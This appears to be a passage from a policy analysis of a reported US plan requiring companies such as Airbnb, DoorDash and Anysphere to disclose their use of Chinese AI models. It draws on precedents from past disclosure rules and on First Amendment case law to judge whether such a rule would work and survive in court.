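A journalist could use the notices to compile a list of companies, a corporate buyer could add a question about Chinese models to its contracts, and congressional staff could decide whom to investigate next. These readers may matter more than ordinary customers. Airbnb might also switch models before anyone reacted, because its lawyers expected trouble.

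Governments have often tried to change companies' behaviour through disclosure rules. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, a law article about one such rule, notes that few studies have examined whether these requirements put pressure on companies.

### Mine-safety records

The most encouraging evidence for the plan comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could study the effect of reporting them to investors. It compared the registered companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report to the SEC.

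At the registered companies' mines, inspectors issued about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and injuries fell by 13%, both relative to the other mines, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, which summarised a draft of the research covering 151 owners. Labour productivity also fell, so the owners seem to have made real changes at some expense.

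Investors were probably the readers who mattered. The researchers found signs of their growing awareness in share prices and mutual funds' holdings. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when conditions in a mine threaten lives.

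Airbnb's use of Qwen is also public, and the study suggests that repeating a known fact can still change behaviour. But the mine owners responded when the information appeared in financial reports. Before that, people had to look for it, as they would for a notice on Airbnb's website. To copy the mining rule, officials would have to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models in annual reports to investors, which would leave out most startups because they are privately owned.

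Investors also have much more reason to care about a dangerous mine, where an accident can kill people and force it to close, than about which model summarises Airbnb's support calls. A mine owner could improve its record gradually, but DoorDash might have to remove all 25 of its Chinese model families before it could take down a notice that said only that it used Chinese AI. If the rule required companies to report how many Chinese models they used, or what they used them for, they would get some credit for cutting back.

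### Conflict minerals

Dodd-Frank also tried to reduce the money that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and nearby countries make from tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. Public companies that need these metals for their products have to investigate where the metals came from and report to the SEC. Schwartz (2015) told a House committee that the first reports were due in 2014.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that about two-thirds of companies filing in the first year could not tell whether their minerals came from the region. Companies with several layers of suppliers found this especially hard, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures*.

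The Responsible Sourcing Network, a campaigning non-profit, analysed the 2015 reports of 122 companies that were especially likely to have conflict minerals in their supply chains. Researchers who used its analysis found that the rule had partly succeeded in increasing disclosure, but companies still differed widely in how fully they complied.

Buying habits also seem to have changed. Accounting researchers found that demand for metal from certified smelters rose after the rule took effect, and that public attention to the disclosures led companies to buy more responsibly. Conflict in the region's mining areas fell relative to other areas. But in eastern Congo, conflict fell in territories with many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and rose in those with many gold mines.

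Gold is easier to smuggle than the other metals, and its origin is very hard to trace once a refiner melts it with other gold. AI models are closer to gold in this respect, since anyone can copy the weights for almost nothing and rename them.

The rule may also have cost shareholders money. Researchers who studied companies' first disclosures estimated that the companies in their sample lost between $6.5 billion and $13.1 billion in market value. Investors may have worried about the cost of tracing minerals, customers' reactions or both, so the estimate does not show how much of the loss came from embarrassment.

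The main lesson for the disclosure plan is that companies had a fairly simple way to respond to bad publicity over conflict minerals. A phone maker could keep using tantalum and require that it come from a certified smelter. No comparable scheme certifies a safe version of Qwen, so Airbnb could get rid of the notice only by replacing the model. Many people also cared about the campaign against conflict minerals, and it seems unlikely that they would care as much about Airbnb's choice of customer-service software.

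### Business with Iran

The reported plan most closely resembles a rule about Iran, because both use disclosure to discourage business with an unfriendly country. Since 2013, companies that report to the SEC have had to disclose certain dealings with Iran, however small. The disclosures go to the president and congressional committees, and the public can read them online, according to JD Supra's *10Qs and 10Ks Now Required to Include Transactions Subject to Economic Sanctions*.

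Ted Deutch, the Democratic congressman who wrote the requirement, publicised the names of companies that filed notices under it. Vote Smart's *Law Passed by Deutch Shining Light on Corporate Ties to Iran* reproduces his statement, which mentions Citigroup, PepsiCo and the department-store company Neiman Marcus. The Washington Free Beacon counted more than 90 companies that filed notices soon after the rule took effect, including Thomson Reuters, which now uses Qwen.

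There is little evidence that embarrassment made these companies leave Iran. Sanctions already outlawed much of the business, and the penalties were far worse than bad publicity. After Washington eased the sanctions in 2016, companies filed hundreds of notices, according to a law firm's survey on JD Supra. They evidently thought some legal business was worth doing even though they had to disclose it. Others may have stayed away to avoid filing a notice, but the survey would not include them.

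The law firm knew of no case in which the SEC had punished a company for breaking the rule. It also found that companies tended to report out of caution. If they did the same with Chinese AI, a company whose lawyers were unsure whether a supplier's spam filter used a Chinese model might file the same notice as one that ran its whole customer service on Qwen.

### Labels on meat

Country-of-origin labels are a better guide to how ordinary shoppers might react. From 2009, American shops had to label beef and pork with the countries where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered, or with a broader statement of origin. In surveys and experiments, many shoppers said they would pay more for American meat.

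US shoppers do not seem to have changed what they bought after stores had to label meat with its country of origin. *Revealed Demand for Country-of-Origin Labeling of Meat in the United States* (Taylor and Tonsor, 2013) used grocery-store sales records to compare demand before and after the rule and found no significant change. Related survey work found that most shoppers did not know the rule existed.

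This is discouraging for the plan, because the beef label was on the packet, whereas Airbnb's notice would be harder to find. A guest choosing a flat would also probably care about the price and location first. But Chinese AI might provoke a stronger reaction than Canadian beef, especially from guests who thought the Chinese government could read their messages.

Meat companies had a reason to change what they bought, even though shoppers had hardly reacted. They had to separate animals by country and record where each one came from, so it was cheaper to buy only American animals. The World Trade Organization ruled that this put Canadian and Mexican livestock at an unfair disadvantage. Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork in December 2015, after the organisation authorised about $1 billion a year in retaliation.

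A disclosure rule for AI could work in the same way. If a startup had to trace every model in every tool it bought, its lawyers might tell it to ban Chinese models to avoid the work. Officials would then get the result they wanted because of the paperwork, not because the public was better informed. The burden would also be heaviest for companies too small to have compliance staff.

### How people react to AI and to China

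*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with participants such as students and investors. People who admitted using AI for their work were generally trusted less than people who said nothing about it, but trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. That should make companies less willing to hide their use of a Chinese model if they expect to be caught, as Anysphere was over Kimi.

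Customers have also bought less when companies disclosed their use of AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) examined sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot revealed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

Neither result shows what would happen if Airbnb posted its notice. Both studies measured the effect of learning that AI was involved, and guests who use Airbnb's automated agent presumably know that already. The notice would tell them only that some of the AI was Chinese.

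In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 77% of Americans viewed China unfavourably. Yet that January, DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, even though news reports widely described it as Chinese. The app sends users' messages to DeepSeek, which exposes them to a risk that Airbnb says its guests do not face. People who install a free app out of curiosity are not typical of the country, but the episode shows that a general dislike of China may have little effect on what people do.

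An experiment could separate the two effects fairly cheaply. Researchers could give all participants the same automated travel assistant and tell them it was AI. They would tell one group that an American company had trained the model, a second that a Chinese company had, and a third nothing about its origin. Adding "runs only on American servers" to some of the labels would test whether that reassurance helped. The best measure would be whether people booked, since shoppers' behaviour can differ widely from their survey answers, as the meat labels show.

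### After Congress named three companies

Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash have already faced harsher treatment than the plan would impose. The House committees named them and, according to Jones, the letters to Airbnb and Anysphere asked for employees involved in the decisions to attend a briefing in person. A company would not face that merely for posting a notice.

Airbnb still used Qwen in November, seven months after the committees' letter, though it had become more guarded in public.

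DoorDash is stronger evidence that publicity alone may not be enough. It told the committees that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why it was still using them in November. However, it had received its letter less than four months earlier and may have been waiting to see what the government would do.

Only Anysphere has said that it might stop using Chinese open-weight models. It "plans to explore phasing out" them because of "geopolitical risk", according to the committees' findings in Constantin (2026), *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. The company had made no decision and set no timetable.

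The timing makes it doubtful that embarrassment was the main reason. In May, two months after a developer exposed Composer 2's origins, Anysphere released Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi base and this time named it. It may have been too late to start again with a different model, but the exposure clearly led Anysphere to tell customers which base it used before it led the company to change models.

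By then, Anysphere also had a commercial reason to leave Kimi. In June, its chief executive, Michael Truell, described a new model the company was training from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, on more than 100,000 processors. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that the SpaceX takeover would give Cursor 10 to 20 times as much computing power as before. Anysphere had needed another company's base model partly because training one is expensive, and now it could afford to train its own. The two companies were preparing to release their first joint model in early July, according to Constantin (2026), *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*.

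"Geopolitical risk" could also mean several things. Anysphere might fear that the US government would sanction Moonshot or that the Chinese government would withhold the next Kimi model. Neither risk depends much on what programmers think of a Chinese model, and a website notice would not make either more likely.

There have been no reports of customers leaving any of the three companies because of the Chinese models. The news about Kimi did not stop SpaceX from buying Anysphere, though SpaceX may have cared little about a base model it could replace. A backlash is possible. Constantin reported that the Indian AI company Sarvam, which had support to build a national model, faced one in November when it began selling access to DeepSeek. But Sarvam had presented itself as an alternative to foreign AI, whereas Airbnb's reputation has never depended on using American software.

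Three companies are too few to prove much, especially without a similar group that Congress left alone for comparison. The count also leaves out any company that was considering Qwen in April, read about the letters and quietly chose something else. If the threat of exposure works mainly by deterring new users, it could be effective without changing anything at Airbnb or DoorDash.

### How the rule could backfire

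The easiest way to avoid a notice would be to let a supplier use the Chinese model instead. DoorDash could shut down its own Kimi system and buy a code-review product built on a renamed Kimi. Unless the rule covered suppliers, DoorDash would then disclose less Chinese AI use on its website even though the same model still reviewed its code. It would also know less about the model than when it ran Kimi itself, and might respond more slowly if researchers found a flaw.

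Some companies would drop Chinese models even where they were useful and fairly safe. A company more cautious than Hugging Face might have removed GLM 5.2 from its systems months before the July break-in to avoid posting a notice on its website, and then had no suitable model when the attack came.

If most large companies posted the same notice, readers might soon ignore it, but the requirement could still change what companies do if they didn't want to be among the first to post one. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law, requires warnings about cancer-causing chemicals in places such as car parks, cafés and hotels, and most customers ignore them. Yet in 2012, after California added a chemical in caramel colouring to the law's list, Coca-Cola and Pepsi had their suppliers change how they made it, because otherwise the companies might have had to put a cancer warning on their drinks.

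That fear would be strongest at first and would probably fade as more companies posted notices. The three companies Congress named got almost all the attention from reporters and politicians. If 500 companies disclosed Chinese models on the same day, most would get no attention, and a manager who was nervous about trying Qwen might be reassured to see so many well-known companies on the list.

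## Whether the government can require disclosure

Neither office in the Reuters story could order Airbnb to post a notice unless a law authorized it. Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to advise the president and gave it no power over private companies. The Treasury has such power, but mainly in sanctions, banking and taxes. Trump could sign an executive order, but it would bind Airbnb only if it rested on a law Congress had passed.

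The Reuters story that ChinaTechNews.com reprinted gives no legal basis for the plan, so officials may not have chosen one. Even with a suitable law, the plan would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.

| Legal route | Whom it covers | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Reports to the government; public notices are doubtful |
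| ICTS rules | Suppliers and users of technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control | Reports to the government; perhaps notices as a condition of use |
| Securities law | Companies that file reports with the SEC | Public filings |
| Consumer-protection law | Most businesses that sell to the public | Public notices where silence would deceive customers |
| Procurement conditions | Federal contractors | Reports to the agencies that hire them |
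| A new statute | Whomever Congress chooses | Either |

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), on which most American sanctions are based, lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. *Regulate, Don't Ban*, in Just Security, reports that officials suggested an emergency declaration against Chinese models in July. It calls using national security laws to enforce a company's intellectual property rights "a clear abuse". That objection would be weaker if officials justified the declaration by citing backdoors or dependence instead of copying.

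IEEPA also lets the president require people to keep records of the transactions it covers and give the government complete information about them under oath. Banks already have to report property they freeze under sanctions, usually within ten business days. DoorDash might similarly have to give the Treasury a list of the Chinese models it uses, but the reporting provision doesn't mention telling customers. A court may also hesitate to read a power to require disclosure to customers into the law's more general wording, since the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs.

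Airbnb could argue that the law doesn't cover its use of Qwen. The company has no contract with Alibaba and has never paid it, so it is unclear what interest Alibaba has in a copy of the model on an American server. The Treasury reads "interest" broadly and might cite Alibaba's copyright, if model weights can be copyrighted.

Congress has also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A file of model weights that anyone can download resembles a publication, though companies use it more like a machine. No court has decided which comparison is better. If the exemption covers weights, the government would have to argue that requiring a report about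 a model is different from regulating its import.

### The ICTS precedents

The Commerce Department's ICTS rules fit the subject better because they expressly cover the use of software from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. But they also rest on IEEPA, so the same exemption applies. Neither of the main precedents involved a notice to the public.

In June 2024, the department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and later that year from updating it. Americans who already had the software could keep using it at their own risk. The ban worked because Kaspersky sold its software to customers and sent them updates. Alibaba does neither for a company that downloads Qwen and runs it without Alibaba's help.

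The 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles puts more of the work on companies operating in America. Carmakers and importers must declare to Commerce that they are complying, but they don't have to label the cars. The rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own purposes and not shared the result. If Commerce copied that wording, Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen would be covered. An unmodified copy might be exempt, but the exemption requires complete source code that people can read, which weights alone don't provide.

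Commerce can also permit a risky transaction with conditions. It could try to require a public notice as one of them, but it would have to explain how a notice on Airbnb's website, for example, makes Qwen safer. No court has ruled on a condition like that.

### Other agencies and Congress

The SEC can require public statements from companies that file reports with it, which include Airbnb and DoorDash but not most startups. Congress ordered the SEC's rules on conflict minerals and Iran. Without a similar order, the SEC would have to justify an AI rule as useful to investors, and few investors would care about a choice of model that saves Airbnb perhaps $2 million a year. The SEC also seems unlikely to write such a rule unless ordered to, since it stopped defending its climate-disclosure rule in March 2025.

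The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, including by leaving out something important. Its best case would be against a product like Composer 2, which Anysphere launched without naming the Chinese model it was built on. A case against Airbnb would be harder, since most guests probably have no belief about who trained its assistant. DoorDash's internal code review doesn't deceive customers. A general FTC rule would require evidence that the deception was widespread, and such rules usually take years.

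Under a 2018 law, federal agencies generally can't hire a contractor that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment in an important system, even for work unrelated to the contract. Contractors must check whether they use such equipment and tell the government. A similar procurement rule could require contractors to disclose their use of Chinese models, including in their private business, but it wouldn't apply to companies without federal contracts, and the disclosures would go to officials rather than the public.

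Requiring contractors to post notices for their private customers would be legally riskier. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition applied beyond the work the government was funding.

A new statute would be the firmest basis for requiring disclosure. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a House bill that would have the FTC set disclosure requirements for the data used to train major AI models. That bill covers developers, but Congress could have the FTC set similar requirements for companies that deploy the models. The bill The Star reported on in September avoids the problem of compelled speech, because the government would publicise the risks itself and companies would not have to say anything.

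### How courts judge a compelled notice

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure rules survive this test, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold.

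A stricter test, from the case *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech more generally. Commercial speech is roughly speech connected with selling something. The government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. This test gives a judge more room to ask for evidence that a notice works.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say, unless the speech is commercial. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

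The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, has decided the two cases most like this one. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), it upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. The industry argued that *Zauderer* covered only disclosures that correct a deception. The court disagreed, citing consumers' interest in knowing where their food comes from and the long history of origin labels. Meat companies also disliked the word "slaughtered", but the rule let them use "harvested" instead.

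Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result for a different reason. In his view, the government's traditional interest in helping American producers compete with foreign ones justified the labels. He thought that giving consumers information could not be enough by itself, since every disclosure rule does that.

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the same court struck down the part of the conflict-minerals rule that required some companies to state in their reports and on their websites that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The majority thought this made companies accept moral blame for a war. In an earlier opinion in the case, it had written that the rule forced a company to "confess blood on its hands".

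The majority also limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale, and found no adequate evidence that the statement would reduce the fighting. Companies still had to investigate their minerals and file reports. The earlier opinion had suggested that the government could use the companies' information to publish its own list of products. Officials could publish a similar list for Chinese AI if they had the power to collect the information.

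Since then, the Supreme Court has made the "uncontroversial" requirement harder to satisfy. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion was a controversial subject.

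California also lost on a much more ordinary-looking requirement that unlicensed centres state, truthfully, that they had no medical licence. The state hadn't shown that people were confused, and its rules could require the notice in as many as 13 languages. Still, the Court wrote that it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products".

### The rulings of 2026

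The closest AI case concerns a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data on their websites. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test anyway, since the Supreme Court has rarely used the *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising.

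It was a narrow win for California. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed, and noted that consumers' curiosity is generally not a good enough reason for a disclosure law. xAI's appeal reached a hearing on 18 November, the day Reuters published its story, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

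The case has divided people who care about free speech. In a brief summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues that the public needs more transparency about AI systems. xAI (2026) argued in a Supreme Court brief in March that compelled speech should typically get strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, had defined commercial speech too broadly.

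On 9 November, in a ruling on two California climate laws, the Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably could not make them report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, or publish assessments of their climate risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court applied intermediate scrutiny to a company's facts about itself, and strict scrutiny to information held by others and to "subjective, value-laden judgments".

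Requiring Airbnb to name the model in its own assistant resembles requiring a company to report its own emissions. Requiring a hospital to report which models its software suppliers use looks more like the supply-chain rule. That comparison isn't exact, because a supplier can name the model it uses, while companies often have to estimate their suppliers' emissions. If the rule made Airbnb assess how dangerous Qwen was, it would resemble the climate-risk reports.

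This ruling also isn't final. It decides only what California can enforce while the lawsuit continues, and either side may ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear it, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

### Two possible notices

Suppose the government made Airbnb post one of these sentences beside its assistant:

- "This service uses Qwen, developed by Alibaba."
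- "This service relies on Chinese AI."

No court has considered either notice, so whether they would survive a challenge is a matter of judgment. The first would probably count as factual, because Airbnb can check every word and its chief executive has publicly said much the same thing. It also describes part of Airbnb's own service.

Airbnb could object that Chinese AI is controversial. In 2019, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld a local requirement that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, even though people disagreed about the danger. The court said the notice did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy" (quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold). But later decisions rejected cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. The Qwen sentence seems easier to defend than any of these warnings because it doesn't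 claim that Qwen is dangerous.

The government's reason for requiring disclosure may be the weaker point. American law has required origin labels on imported goods for more than a century, but it has no similar tradition for software. Officials could cite national security. The House committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, IANS reported. That would help show that the Chinese military uses such models, but a judge might still ask how telling Airbnb's guests about Qwen makes anyone safer. The case is stronger for a coding tool like Cursor, whose customers may have security rules about the models their programmers use.

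A notice saying "This service relies on Chinese AI" would be easier to challenge. Airbnb could dispute "relies", since it says its AI runs overwhelmingly on American models, though the government would no doubt cite the 2025 remark by Airbnb's chief executive about "relying a lot" on Qwen. Cursor could dispute "Chinese", because it did most of the computing for Composer 2 itself. Some Airbnb guests would probably also conclude that their messages were going to China, and it is hard to defend a notice as informing people if it misleads them.

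Yet the second sentence is much milder than a statement about financing a war, and it names only a country, as a label such as "Product of Canada" does. A court could uphold a requirement to include it, especially if companies were free to add that the model runs on American servers. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that classed some foreign films as "political propaganda" and required a notice with them, though the notice didn't use that phrase. The Court did so partly because people showing the films could add their own explanations.

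Where the notice appears also matters. Airbnb's notice would be next to the service it describes, like a label on meat. If DoorDash had to announce on its website that its engineers use Kimi to check code, diners would learn nothing about their order. DoorDash could argue that the notice isn't commercial speech and that strict scrutiny should apply. A confidential report to the Commerce Department would probably raise fewer problems, because DoorDash would not have to deliver the government's message to its customers.

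### If the purpose is to shame companies

A disclosure rule can survive a legal challenge even if the government hopes it will change behaviour. The Ninth Circuit accepted reducing emissions as a substantial interest when it let California require companies to report their emissions, according to Morrison Foerster. Kavanaugh's opinion in the meat case suggests that he, at least, might accept an openly stated aim of helping American AI developers.

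If the government openly aimed to discourage the use of Chinese models, it would have to prove something different. A clear and accurate notice informs customers almost by definition, but the government may need evidence that notices would also make a company like Airbnb give up Qwen, and there isn't much. It would also have to defend its choice of words. A judge who knew that officials wanted to embarrass companies might see "relies on Chinese AI" as an accusation, even though the same words might have passed as a plain statement of origin in a routine labelling rule.

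Choosing disclosure over regulation could also hurt the administration in court. One reason the Ninth Circuit rejected California's climate-risk reporting requirement was that the state could regulate emissions directly without making companies speak. By the same reasoning, a court applying strict scrutiny might say the government should restrict risky uses of Qwen instead of making Airbnb disclose them. Officials reportedly liked disclosure because it avoided such restrictions.

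The unattributed phrase "name and shame" in the Reuters story would not be strong evidence of the government's purpose. Bernal gave little weight to similar evidence in the xAI case. The company argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models said, relying on language from a labour group that supported the law. Bernal looked instead at the law's text and found nothing in it about controlling the models' answers.

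A statement by Bessent would be more damaging than an unattributed phrase, and a sentence in the rule itself would be worse still. But leaving out the real purpose is also risky. In 2019, the Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason the Commerce Department gave was "contrived". A company could make the same argument if an agency claimed it only wanted to inform customers while its officials discussed pushing companies off Qwen in emails.

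*Test, Standardize, Restrict* in Just Security argues for restrictions based on published tests and predicts that the evidence would help them survive a legal challenge. Evidence should help a disclosure rule as well. If CAISI had found a serious flaw in a particular version of Qwen, the government could explain why a customer needed to know which version a company used. A rule requiring companies to say only that their AI was Chinese would be much harder to justify.

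### Banning the weights

Banning Chinese models raises a different free-speech issue from requiring disclosure. A required notice would make Airbnb say something it would prefer not to, while a ban on downloading Qwen would stop people from publishing, sharing or receiving it. Kyle Chan of Brookings warned that a ban "could enter into first amendment speech issues", according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*.

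EFF, a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. It argues that courts then recognised code as speech and that the same principle should protect language models. The principle applies less clearly to a model's weights than to code a programmer wrote, because training produces the weights and people can't read them. No court has settled how much protection weights get.

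An older precedent, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), supports a right to receive material from China. The Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda", in this case including a copy of the *Peking Review*, until the recipient asked for it. The Court thought people would hesitate to request something the government had condemned. Airbnb might try to use the case against a notice too, since officials hope companies will hesitate in a similar way. But Airbnb's customer-service tool is not a political magazine, and the company could keep using Qwen without asking anyone's permission.

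The government's best recent precedent for a ban is the TikTok case. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Court relied on the danger that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users. That reasoning would help the government against an app that sends messages to DeepSeek's servers in China, but much less against a copy of Qwen on Amazon's servers, because Alibaba receives no user data from it.
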